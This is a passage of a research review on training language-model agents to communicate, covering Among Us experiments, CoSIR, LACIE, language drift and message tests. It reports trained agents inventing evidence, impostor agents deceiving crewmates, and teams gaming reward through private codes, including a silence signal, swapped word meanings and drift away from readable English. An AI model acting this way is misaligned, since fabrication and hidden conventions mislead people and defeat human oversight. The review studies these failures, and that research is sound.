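H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, m is the message, and x is the speaker's history. The loss is low when messages vary a lot across situations but are fairly predictable within any one of them. The listener's extra loss is

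L_listen = −Σₐ | π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′) |

Here x is the listener's history, x′ is the same history with the messages removed, and π̄ is an estimate of what the listener would do without them. The loss falls as messages change the listener's actions more. Neither formula depends on whether a message is useful, so neither requires a known right answer.

In the second test, Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find the treasure but never reach it, while its partner can reach it but has to search four tunnels. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which the agents learned to communicate.

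| Extra loss | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

These losses got the agents to use the channel, but not always well. In a typical successful Treasure Hunt run, the finder reported only on the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the rest. Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, but this didn't help in either game. They suggest that the same symbol may be the most influential whatever the speaker has seen, so rewarding influence need not make messages informative.

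Language models avoid the worst of this deadlock because their words already mean something. A reward for winning is still weak feedback, because a single win or loss at the end gives little indication of which messages helped. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player at a time, with fixed models in the other seats, on six games in which players have secret roles and must work out who is who. In Avalon, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. In Werewolf it reached 0.88 and then fell back to 0.38, and in One Night Werewolf it ended about where it began. Only Secret Hitler, where elections and policies give clear evidence about the teams, showed a convincing result, at about 0.63.

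### The Among Us game

Sarkar and colleagues gave their agents feedback after every message. They built a simplified version of Among Us, a video game in which a crew tries to finish its work while a hidden impostor kills its members. Their standard setup has five players, one of them the impostor, in a 2 × 2 grid of rooms. Each crewmate has four tasks to complete in particular rooms. Players receive a short written description of their room and who else is in it. A crewmate sees nothing while it works on a task, so it can miss a murder in the same room.

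When a player reports a body, everyone meets. The living players each speak twice, in random order, using at most 20 tokens each time, and then vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game, unless there is a tie or abstention wins. The crewmates earn +1 if they eject the impostor or finish all their tasks, and −1 if only one of them is left with the impostor.

Before the first message and after each one, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for if it had to choose immediately, and reads off the probability that the crewmate's language model gives to each name. These surveys don't affect the game, but they show how each message changed what the others believed.

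The players run on RWKV, a language model that handles long texts efficiently, which matters because one player's history can reach tens of thousands of tokens. The main version has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Sarkar and colleagues used no recordings of people playing or talking about the game.

### How the crewmates learn

The starting point is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model's language:

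L_RL = −E Σₜ [ γᵗ·rₜ − λ_NL · log( π(aₜ | τₜ) / π_base(aₜ | τₜ) ) ]

The reward rₜ covers winning, losing and finishing tasks, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The logarithm is positive when the trained model gives an action or word a higher probability than the base model did, so on average it costs the model something to move away from ordinary English. (The paper prints a plus sign before this term, which would reward moving away, but its text describes a penalty.)

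For listening, the training program uses the surveys and its knowledge of who the impostor is. If q is a vote for the true impostor, a crewmate's listening loss is

L_L = −log π(q | τₜ)

A crewmate that assigns a probability of 0.25 to the impostor has a loss of 1.39, and one that assigns 0.90 has a loss of 0.11. This is supervised learning, because the program supplies the correct answer each time. A crewmate can therefore learn from any recorded game, including one its team lost. It learns to infer the impostor's identity from what it saw and what others told it.

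No such answer exists for speaking, since nobody can list the correct things to say. Sarkar and colleagues instead add up the living crewmates' beliefs in the true impostor and reward the speaker for the change:

Bₜ = Σₖ πᵏ(q | τₜᵏ), summed over all living crewmates k

rₛ = Bₜ − Bₜ′

where t′ is the time of the previous survey. Imagine a six-player game with four crewmates still alive. One of them saw Red kill someone and is already 90% sure. The others, who did not see it, give Red 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40. The witness speaks, and their beliefs rise to 0.55, 0.45 and 0.60, while its own stays at 0.90. The total goes from 1.80 to 2.50, so the witness earns 0.70. If it then repeats itself and nobody's belief changes, it earns nothing more.

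The reward depends on how a message changes the other players' beliefs, not on whether the message is true. A crewmate that saw nothing and invented the same story about Red would also earn 0.70. It would lose reward if it turned the others against an innocent player, so training discourages leading them to a false conclusion but doesn't discourage inventing evidence for a true one.

The complete method adds the listening loss to L_RL, subtracts the weighted speaking reward, and includes a world-modelling loss:

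L_WM = −λ_WM · log π(oₜ₊₁ | τₜ, aₜ)

Training the model to predict its next observation, such as who will be in the next room, helps it remember earlier events. It also continues to train the model to produce descriptions as well as choose actions.

One crewmate in every team is frozen and doesn't learn during this training. It uses an earlier version of the model that had practised only listening, on games with random moves and the base model's dialogue. The other crewmates therefore have to work with a partner that won't adopt the new habits they develop.

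### What the crewmates learned

The untrained models won less than 20% of their games. In the standard version, the full method won twice as often as reinforcement learning alone, and more than three times as often as an untrained model with 7 billion parameters. The methods ranked in broadly the same order with other room layouts, numbers of tasks and numbers of players.

Adding the listening loss raised the win rate sharply and accounted for most of the improvement over plain reinforcement learning. The speaking reward added relatively little. Crewmates trained without it already shared their suspicions, apparently because the base model could write sensible messages once it had something to report. Listening training also mattered more than model size. With it, a model with 169 million parameters identified the impostor 60% of the time, compared with 22% for the untrained model with 7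 billion.

Reinforcement learning alone could even destroy a model's ability to listen. When Sarkar and colleagues started from a model that had learned to listen and rewarded it only for playing well, it soon went back to voting for every player with equal probability. A single vote is only loosely connected to the result, since a crewmate can vote correctly and lose, or vote for the wrong player and win because the others chose correctly.

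Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained the two skills separately. One of their models improved from about 55% to 78% at identifying players' hidden teams in Avalon, and every other model with a completed run improved too. Training models to steer votes in One Night Werewolf gave less consistent gains, from 2.1% to 28.7% depending on the model. When Qwen3-4B had neither kind of training, telling it to plan how to influence others reduced its team's win rate in Werewolf from 21% to 12%. Telling it to track hidden roles as well raised the rate to 34%, so persuasion seems to help only when the speaker has a reasonable idea of the truth.

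A fixed impostor might be easy to beat with a trick, so Sarkar and colleagues also trained new impostors against the crewmates, with the speaking reward reversed. The two sides then took turns adapting to each other. The crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56 across training runs. The impostors learned to copy the crewmates' way of talking and to accuse someone else. Crewmates that had not seen the murder tended to support what others claimed, which sometimes helped the impostor.

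Trained crewmates usually named a suspect, and they often gave evidence in the style of the game's own descriptions, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)". They invented some of this evidence. In one sample game, Yellow found Purple's body in room (2,0). Green then told the meeting that the body was in room (1,0) and that Red had killed Blue, although Blue was still alive. Red was the impostor, and the crew ejected it. In another sample game, Purple's last message named Pink as a killer, but Purple then voted with Pink against an innocent crewmate. Messages in this game are therefore not a reliable guide to what the speaker saw or how it will vote. Sarkar and colleagues consider the invented evidence potentially dangerous outside the game and want later work to train for truthfulness.

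### Three ways the training failed

In earlier versions of the training, the agents raised the reward without useful conversation. The first failure was a form of language drift. When the penalty for departing from the base model's language was too small, the agents were writing random tokens after a few rounds and their play stopped improving. Sarkar and colleagues fixed this by carefully adjusting the penalty.

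In the second failure, the crewmates, who were all learning at once, came to use silence to recognize each other. They sent blank lines when it was their turn to speak. Only the impostor wrote anything, so they voted out whoever spoke. In a related strategy, they all waited in the starting room and then voted out anyone who left. These teams won nearly every game in the first round of training, but an impostor that knew the rule could easily beat them, and they would eject a newcomer that tried to help by speaking. The frozen crewmate solved this problem because it continued to talk and move as before, so a team that ejected every speaker would sometimes eject a crewmate.

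The third failure came from having one model both act and talk. Reinforcement learning made the tokens for moves more likely overall, and they began to appear in the middle of discussions. The world-modelling loss corrected this by regularly training the model to predict ordinary descriptive text. It also made the agents' messages resemble the game's observations, and so should make the messages easier for an unfamiliar partner to understand.

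Sarkar and colleagues used the same frozen, listening-only model as a teammate in training and in their main comparison of win rates. The results show that the method prevents some private conventions, but they don't measure how the crewmates would do with partners they had never met.

The password failure is also a reason for caution about near-perfect scores elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues later trained every player on one side together, with rewards for identifying roles and for moving group decisions in the right direction. In six-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 0.25 to nearly 1.0. Human raters judged the trained behaviour more strategic and persuasive, which is evidence against a signal as crude as silence. But players that always train together could still share a subtler signal, and pairing them with players from other training runs would be a better check.

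### Rewarding evidence instead of effect

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) directly address invented evidence in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. Their method, CoSIR, uses a simple task in which every fact can be checked. Two to four agents choose among four options, each rated −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes. The best option has the highest total, but each agent sees only some of the ratings.

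Where Sarkar and colleagues ask the agents what they believe, CoSIR calculates what they ought to believe. A separate program considers every complete table that fits the ratings an agent has seen or heard, and works out how often each option comes out best. The team's surprisal is

Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ)

where y* is the best option and Kᵢ is everything agent i has been told. A message's value is the amount by which it lowers Φ. If a rating raises the correct option's probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth two bits. Repeating a rating that everyone knows is worth nothing.

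The Among Us reward gives the same credit for raising a belief from 0.01 to 0.11 as for raising it from 0.80 to 0.90. CoSIR uses a logarithm, which makes the first change 3.46 bits and the second 0.17, so it gives far more credit for helping a teammate that has almost ruled out the right answer.

A statement earns this credit only if it is true and the speaker has evidence for it, from its own part of the table or from a teammate. A correct guess earns nothing, and an invented rating brings a penalty. Chen and colleagues don't reduce a speaker's credit for reporting a true fact that misleads at first. For example, mentioning early that the best option is poor on one attribute can lower that option's estimated probability. An agent can earn credit for a question, based on how much a truthful answer would help. A separate reward for its private choices and calculations encourages it to use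 what it hears.

### Training a speaker against a model of its listener

A speaker that learns from its listeners' reactions can learn to exploit their weaknesses. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) reports that speakers exploited overconfident listener models and developed conventions that failed with other listeners. Training with a group of listeners avoided this, because the group was less overconfident and a trick that works on one listener may not work on the rest.

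Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, use a speaker-listener game to teach a model to sound as confident as it should. The speaker writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model plays a listener who doesn't know the answer and decides whether to accept each one. The researchers first remove the answer itself from the text, so the listener has to judge by how it is worded. Training then favours some outcomes over others:

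correct and accepted = wrong and rejected > correct and rejected > wrong and accepted

The worst outcome is that the listener believes a wrong answer. A speaker can avoid this by hedging when it is unsure, and can get correct answers accepted by sounding certain or adding details.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested the messages on people. Five annotators judged answers as though they came from a teammate in a trivia game, and the analysis excluded questions they could answer themselves. The original model gave 37 correct answers out of 79, and the trained model gave 37 out of 78. People accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model but only 17 from the trained one, while the number of correct answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. The trained model was about as accurate as the original, but people could tell more easily when to trust it. The study is small, but it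 is direct evidence that training against a simulated listener can help human listeners.

The training that produced this gain also made the model answer less often. On a larger test, it declined 25% of the questions, compared with under 1% before training. Some of its confident answers were also rather rude, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that people may not enjoy having such a teammate. Stengel-Eskin's more recent *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills* describes similar games for teaching models to respond sensibly to persuasion and to report their reasoning faithfully.

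### Rewriting instructions and protocols

*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) trains agents by improving their written instructions rather than changing the language model itself. After a batch of games, one language model reads the complete record of each game and writes an assessment of how every agent's actions affected the result. Another turns each assessment into suggested changes. The system then merges the suggestions from different games and rewrites each agent's instructions. The agents still act separately during play.

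LangMARL gives each agent its own share of the credit or blame, because a comment on the whole team's result can lead a good player to change for the worse. Yao and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. In a kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone, LangMARL scored 148.9 after five rounds, compared with 138.5 for the best competing method and 73.3 for a fixed prompt. Replacing the individual assessments with feedback for the whole team clearly lowered the scores.

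This approach produces instructions that a person can read and edit. But its results are only indirect evidence about communication, because the agents in Overcooked only move and do kitchen tasks. A message would receive credit only if the model that reads the record identified the message as having made a difference.

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a language model to design the communication instead. Given a description of the game and of what each agent observes, the model writes a short program that turns observations into messages. The system then trains a decoder to reconstruct the full state of the game from one agent's observations and the messages it receives. It counts a feature d of the state as known to agent i if

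‖ŝᵢ,d − s_d‖² ≤ α

where ŝ is the reconstruction, s is the true value, and α is the permitted error. The language model revises the program twice, first to supply what agents fail to reconstruct and then to help those that know less than the others.

In one StarCraft II task, a scout can see an enemy that ten teammates need to attack together. The first program sent the enemy's position relative to the scout, which is little use to a teammate that doesn't know where the scout is. The two Grok agents had a similar problem with their maze coordinates, but here the training program could detect it by comparing each reconstruction with the true state. The second program added information about the scout's position, and the third added a common reference point and labels for the teammates. The average win rate across the StarCraft tasks was 68.5% with the first program, 77.8% with the second and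 82.9% with the third.

The messages are numbers, so a person or an unfamiliar agent would need the program to interpret them. But the agents don't have to call a language model while they play, and they can't invent evidence because the program computes every message from what they observed.

### What the training program has to know

Most of these methods depend on information that the agents won't have when they work.

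| Method | What training must know | Effect of a false message |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling and listening losses | Only the team's reward | No direct penalty |
| Among Us training | The true impostor and each crewmate's beliefs | A penalty only if it lowers belief in the impostor |
| CoSIR | The full table, the best option and what each agent has been told | A penalty if the speaker invented it |
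| LACIE | The right answers and a model of the listener | Lowest rank if the listener accepts a wrong answer |
| LangMARL | Complete records of games and their results | Depends on what the reviewing model notices |
| LLM-written protocol | The full state of the game | Does not arise, because a program computes the messages |

This is easy to arrange in a game or quiz, but much harder when a team is investigating a fault or choosing a medical treatment and nobody yet knows the answer. Sarkar and colleagues note that someone also has to decide what the agents should predict. In Among Us that is obviously the impostor, but in other tasks it may be unclear which hidden fact matters.

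One way around this is to train where the answers are known and hope that the habits carry over. CoSIR is the best evidence here that they can. After training only on rating tables, three small language models each improved on all seven of the other collaboration tasks that Chen and colleagues tried, including mathematics problems and questions whose answers lay in separate documents. The gains averaged between 3.5 and 4.6 points out of 100 per task, compared with between 0.2 and 1.6 points when training on the same game rewarded only the final result. But when copies of the strongest model had to make decisions from facts divided among them, training raised the share of private facts they disclosed only from 68.5% to 74.3%.

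## Keeping messages in human language and tied to the world

CoSIR can penalise an invented rating because a program can check each statement against the full table. Most reward-based training has no such check. A team gets the same reward whether its members use English words in the ordinary way or give them private meanings, so their messages can move away from human usage while the score goes up, which researchers call language drift.

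### How messages go wrong while reward rises

Suppose a scout sees prey to the north or to the south, with equal chance, and sends one word to a hunter, who then walks in one direction. They earn 1 if the hunter finds the prey and 0 otherwise. Let q be the probability that the scout uses "north" and "south" in their English sense, and r the probability that the hunter reads them that way. Their expected reward is

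q·r + (1 − q)(1 − r)

The pair earns 1 every time if q and r are both 1 or both 0. When both are 0, the agents have swapped the two words, but you can't detect the swap from the score. If a person then takes the hunter's place, r becomes 1 and the expected reward becomes q, which is 0. The person always walks the wrong way and would do better to ignore the scout and guess.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. Structural drift is broken grammar, as when one of the paper's trained speakers described a picture as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. In semantic drift, ordinary words change meaning, as with the scout's "north" or another trained speaker's use of "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the sentence is fluent and true, but the trained partner gets more information from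 it than a person would.

Semantic drift can go so far that a fluent sentence describes nothing the speaker observed. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has to report two elephants and a lion and sends "democracy is a political system". A partner could learn to decode that sentence correctly, and it would pass a grammar check.

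Researchers developed the main remedies around 2019 and 2020, using networks far smaller than today's language models. Each remedy protects something different.

### Penalising distance from a base model

The most common remedy is still in use, and the Among Us crewmates trained with a version of it. Training maximises

E[R(m)] − λ · Σ π(m) · log( π(m) / π_base(m) )

where R(m) is the reward for message m, π is the speaker being trained, and π_base is the language model it started from. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If training finds the best possible speaker, that speaker chooses messages in proportion to

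π_base(m) · exp( R(m) / λ )

In a hypothetical case, a speaker can send either a clear English sentence, which earns an average reward of 0.8, or a garbled string that its partner has learned to read perfectly, which earns 1. The base model gives the sentence a probability of 0.99 and the string a probability of 0.01.

| Weight λ | Chance of the garbled string | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.80 |
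| 0.1 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.87 |
| 0.02 | Over 99% | 1.00 |

The weight sits inside an exponential, so a fairly small change in it can make a fluent speaker's messages unreadable. This helps explain why Sarkar and colleagues had to adjust it so carefully.

The penalty also helps preserve meaning only if the base model's word probabilities depend on what the scout sees. If the base model assigns "north" and "south" equal probability whatever the scout sees, swapping the two words doesn't change the penalty. But if it takes the scout's observation as input and assigns "north" a probability of 95% when the prey is north, always saying "south" in that situation incurs a penalty of 3.0λ, compared with 0.05λ for always saying "north".

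Lazaridou and colleagues measured the penalty's effect in a game where a speaker describes one of two similar cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick it out. They first trained the speaker to write captions and then trained it for reward. Without the penalty, it succeeded 82% of the time with the partner it had trained with and 62% with people. With the penalty, the figures were 79% and 69%. The captioning model had scored 78% with people before any training for reward, so the penalty only partly prevented the drop in success with people.

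### Tying words to pictures

Lee and colleagues chose a task in which they could measure drift exactly. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both first learned to translate using TED talks, then trained together on picture captions. The first agent's reward was the probability the second assigned to the correct German sentence, so the reward did not require the message between them to stay in English.

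They tried adding two terms to this reward:

R = log p_B(German | English) + β_LM · log p_LM(English) + β_G · log p_G(picture | English)

The second term is higher when a separate language model assigns the message a higher probability, and the third is higher when another model can match the message to the picture that the original caption describes. The β weights set how much each term counts. BLEU, in the table below, measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

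| Training on captions | English message (BLEU) | Final German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with picture term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with fluency term | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with both terms | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training on reward alone improved the German but made the English much worse. Most of the improvement didn't require any drift in the English, since training only the second agent raised the German score to 22.37. Letting the first agent change as well added about two points in German and lowered the English score by nearly fifteen.

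One model trained for reward alone used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the reference had "child". No training text connected the two words, but the second agent had learned the new meaning. In the examples that Lee and colleagues print, it correctly wrote the German word for child.

The fluency term repaired the grammar better than the meaning. In one example, about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the agent trained with this term wrote a mostly grammatical sentence but left out "black". The agent trained with the picture term as well included the colour. Lee and colleagues also found that the fluency term alone made the agents overuse common tokens, particularly quotation marks.

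Among the runs where both agents trained on captions, the two terms together gave the best German and English, so limiting drift helped the team here. The English still scored below the 27.18 it had reached before the agents trained together. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints leave the agents a smaller and more stable range of languages to search. But the method needs a picture for every training message and can only protect what a picture shows. It could keep "black jacket" accurate but would do little for "I'll wait here until you come back".

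### Alternating human examples with self-play

Another approach is to return to human examples throughout training. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, asked whether agents should learn from such examples before or after practising with each other. In one game, a speaker used six words to describe an object with six properties. In another, a listener matched an English caption to one of ten pictures.

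Starting with the examples worked better in both. In a small version of the first game, with ten words for ten values, agents that had seen examples of only some words used self-play to assign the others sensibly. Agents that invented a code before seeing the examples ended up using different words for the same value. The scout and hunter show why the order matters. One example is enough to fix the meaning of "north". Self-play then pushes "south" towards the remaining direction, because the pair loses reward if both words mean the same thing.

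Self-play could also undo what the agents had learned. In the picture game, most rounds of self-play made the listener worse at understanding human captions, but the next round of examples more than made up the loss. Alternating between self-play and examples therefore worked much better than one long period of each. Training 50 pairs separately and then teaching a single agent to imitate them improved the results further. The tests used captions people had written earlier, so they measured how well the agents understood English, not how well people understood the agents.

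*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) describes a related remedy, in which new agents repeatedly learn from samples of the previous generation's language. In one example, this method produced "two children dig holes in the earth", while alternating with human examples produced "two children are going holes in the dirt". The method failed on a sentence about skiers in front of a lodge, which the agent had already mistranslated before this training, and produced "the dataare are ahead of the datad".

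Human examples are expensive, so Wu (2021), in *Reinforced Natural Language Interfaces via Entropy Decomposition*, has the system ask for them only when it is unsure what to say. The method starts from the identity

H(M | A, τ) = H(M | τ) − I(M; A | τ)

Here M is the message, A is the listener's action, and τ is the speaker's history. H(M | τ) measures how unpredictable the wording is. When this value is too high, the system asks a person what they would say and trains on the answer. I(M; A | τ) measures how much the message reveals about the listener's action, and the speaker is rewarded for raising it. Swapping "north" and "south" changes neither quantity, so only the person's answers keep the words' English meanings.

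### Choosing among sentences a model proposes

Lazaridou and colleagues found a way to train for reward without changing the language model at all. Their captioning model proposes 20 sentences about the target picture, and a separate network learns which one to send. The version that worked best with people scores each sentence s by

p(target | s, both pictures) · p(s | target picture)

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the right picture after reading the sentence s. The second is the captioning model's probability for s, which favours natural descriptions. This version is called the noisy channel. Another version learns which sentences earn reward.

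The table shows how often the listener chose correctly on the difficult picture pairs. The figures for people come from 400 judgements per speaker.

| Speaker | With its training partner | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no training for reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model retrained for reward, with penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Chooser that learns which sentences earn reward | 92% | 81% |
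| Noisy channel | 83% | 86% |

People did no better than guessing when they listened to the speaker with the best training score. They did better with either chooser than with the captioning model alone. But freezing the language model didn't guarantee true sentences, because some of its proposals were false. The simpler chooser, for example, produced a sentence that placed a tent "in the tree".

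Pragmatic drift is harder to prevent. Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the model's proposals with captions that people had written for the target picture, so every available sentence was natural and accurate. When only the chooser learned from reward, the training partner scored 88% and people scored 92%. When both agents could also adjust how they processed pictures, the partner's score rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess. The partner still picked correctly, perhaps because the two agents had come to associate the sentence with a yellow hat or a darker image.

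A speaker can't form such an agreement with a partner that doesn't learn. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore retrained several speakers with a fixed listener trained on human captions. The penalised speaker improved from 69% to 75% with people and the simpler chooser from 81% to 86%, while the noisy channel barely changed.

### Drift in current language models

Recent measurements of drift mostly concern models that train alone. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either by rewarding correct final answers or by having the models imitate worked solutions. They then cut the reasoning off at different points and asked other models to guess the answer from the remaining text, without the question.

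Training for reward made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than imitation did. It made almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model must discover new behaviour. This seems plausible, though they tested only three models on one set of problems.

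They also found that Llama and Gemma models trained for reward from different random starting points were worse at following one another's reasoning than models trained by imitation. The reward-trained models had apparently drifted in different directions. If the same happens to messages, two teams that start from one language model could become harder to understand, both for each other and for people.

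Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This result is less damaging to human-readable messages than it sounds, because their definition of drift covers the final answer as well as the reasoning. A model that writes perfect English and is always right therefore counts as having drifted far from people, who sometimes make mistakes. The proof doesn't show how much a given limit would lower the reward, and they have not tested it in an experiment. In the translation experiment, the constraints improved the score. But Sullivan and Koller also cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1, who found that a penalty for mixing languages made the model's reasoning easier to read but reduced its performance.

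Comparable measurements for language models that train together by reinforcement learning are hard to find. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that joint training could remove distinctions the agents don't need and reorganise their internal representations around the ones they do need, but its evidence for agents that begin with human language is the 2019 translation experiment. The random tokens in early Among Us training show that drift can happen in larger models, but not how often or how quickly.

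Short messages alone are weak evidence of drift. In *CoopReflect* (2025), driving agents run by language models learned from joint debriefings and settled on messages such as "hold" and "go". People know both words, though "hold" could mean either "stop" or "keep your speed". People also shorten what they say when they repeatedly describe the same thing. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that pairs of people did so by the second mention of an abstract shape, while pairs of language-model agents shortened their descriptions much less.

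### Three tests of a message

The first test is whether the message changes with what the speaker sees or intends to do. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call this positive signalling and show that it can occur even when no agent uses the messages it receives. They trained pairs of agents on simple games with random payoffs, in which each agent could send a symbol before acting. The symbols carried information about the sender's next action. They then replaced every symbol with a random one before delivery. In the smallest games, the link between an agent's symbol and its own action was about as strong with the replacement (0.198) as without it (0.202).

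An agent's symbols tended to vary with its actions because the same layers of its network produced both. When Lowe and colleagues gave each agent a separate network for its symbols, this link almost disappeared.

An informative symbol may also mean something different from what a person would expect. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that trained on photographs of objects but could communicate almost as well about images of pure noise. The agents' symbols changed with the input, but evidently did not stand for dogs or cars.

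The second test replaces the message and checks whether the listener acts differently. Lowe and colleagues call such a response "positive listening". In 89% of their smallest games, and in nearly all the larger ones, changing the message had practically no effect on the other agent's choice. Silencing the channel is a poorer test, because a neural network may behave badly on any unfamiliar input, even if the messages had carried no information. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version that takes the listener's sensitivity into account.

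Toquebiau and colleagues carried out a more informative replacement test with LAMARL. They put trained hunters in an empty grid and inserted messages announcing prey to the north, south, east or west. For each action a, they calculated

c(a) = p(a | message) / p(a | no message) − 1

An action whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 has a value of +0.5. The agents generally became more likely to move in the announced direction, so they were using the words in their English sense. A hunter that had swapped the words' meanings would react just as strongly but move in a different direction from the one announced.

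The result for "Prey West" was less clear, because these agents already tended to go left when they received no message. A high starting probability also limits how large an increase the measure can show, since an action that starts at 0.5 can reach at most +1, whereas one that starts at 0.1 can reach +9. Since no prey was present, the test also shows that the agents followed false messages.

The third test is whether an outsider reads the message correctly. The scout and hunter with swapped words pass the first two tests but fail this one. People are the best outsiders if the agents will work with people, but they are slow and expensive to recruit. In the cartoon game, the fixed listener that learned from human captions predicted people's success reasonably well, so it could replace them in routine checks.

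Another language model may be a poor substitute for a person as a communication partner. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of people and pairs of models both became more accurate and briefer in a communication game, but pairs of one person and one model did not succeed in the same way.

### Scores that can mislead

BLEU rewards shared words and phrases, so it can prefer a wrong message to a right one. Take the reference sentence "the prey is north of the red door". If an agent writes "south" instead of "north", seven of its eight words still match, along with five of seven two-word sequences, three of six three-word sequences and one of five four-word sequences. BLEU combines these as

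(7/8 · 5/7 · 3/6 · 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.5

which is a score of 50. "Go up past the crimson entrance to catch it" would send the hunter the right way, but it shares only the word "the" with the reference and scores 0.

Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings handles paraphrases better but has a similar weakness, since the LangGround message that named the wrong cell still scored high. Matching the style of human messages doesn't guarantee understanding either. When Jones and colleagues prompted models to write more like people, the messages became as short as human ones, but mixed human-model pairs were still less accurate than pairs of the same kind.

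Team reward can mislead in the opposite direction, because anything that helps the team raises it, including a private code. The translation agents improved their German while their English got much worse. Agents may not even be using the words. Lazaridou and Baroni report cases where agents passed information through how many turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what they wrote. LAMARL's agents did better after learning the language even when they never exchanged a message. A higher score after adding language could therefore come from good communication, a private code, or no communication.

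### Are a text-trained model's words grounded before it acts?

A language model learns from text that "north" is the opposite of "south". Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to tie the word to an actual direction or whether the model must first act in an environment and experience the results.

Lazaridou and Baroni argued in 2020 that learning passively from text ignores what people use language for, and that no agent could learn to interact this way. Toquebiau and colleagues object more mildly that agents built on pretrained language models learn to speak and to act separately, whereas children learn the two together.

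To support learning language and action together, they examined LAMARL's internal representations. In every run they evaluated, the groups for north, south, east and west lay around the one for "Center", as on a compass. "South East" lay between "South" and "East". The groups scored 0.59 on a measure of separation whose maximum is 1, compared with 0.06 for their version of LangGround. These results show that language and action can shape each other, but without a comparison to a text-trained model, they don't show that text alone would fail to produce such a map.

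The Among Us results support the critics more directly, because a small model trained on the game identified the impostor far more often than a much larger model that was not. The larger model's general knowledge of what words mean was not enough to work out what they implied in the game. However, both models are weak by current standards.

Those who think text is enough can point to language models' performance on unfamiliar tasks. Li and colleagues' GPT-4 teams, for example, found and defused bombs together without training on the task. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim of 2020, although GPT-4 was also trained with human feedback on its answers. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* reports that multimodal models, which learn from images as well as text, can also identify pictures from one another's descriptions.

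The GPT-4 result is limited as evidence of grounding because a text interface had already described the world in words. The model had to reason about sentences that mentioned bombs and hallways, but it never had to recognise either. Its reasoning sometimes failed, as with the promised move between two unconnected rooms. If the interface had mislabelled north as south, the model would have repeated the error in fluent English.

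Much of the disagreement is therefore about which connection "grounded" refers to. A text-trained model can often keep its messages consistent with a written description of its surroundings, but whether the messages match the actual surroundings depends on the cameras, sensors or programs that supply the description. Researchers could find out what acting adds by giving one model the injected-message test before and after it trains in an environment, with the same interface both times.

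## Getting agents to share what only they know

Agents that share a language and use it accurately can still fail to mention a fact their partners need. Psychologists found this failure in people long before anyone tested for it in machines. In 1985, Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden profile, a group decision in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling their private facts. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise the human studies that followed. These studies found that groups talk much more about facts they all know than about facts only one member knows, and that they find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have every fact.

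A fact that everyone in a group knows is more likely to come up than a fact only one member knows, simply because more people can mention it. If each of four people independently has a 0.3 probability of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, compared with 0.3 for a fact known to only one.

### The evacuation task

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned the method into HiddenBench, a benchmark for LLM agents. In one task, four agents must choose whether to evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill.

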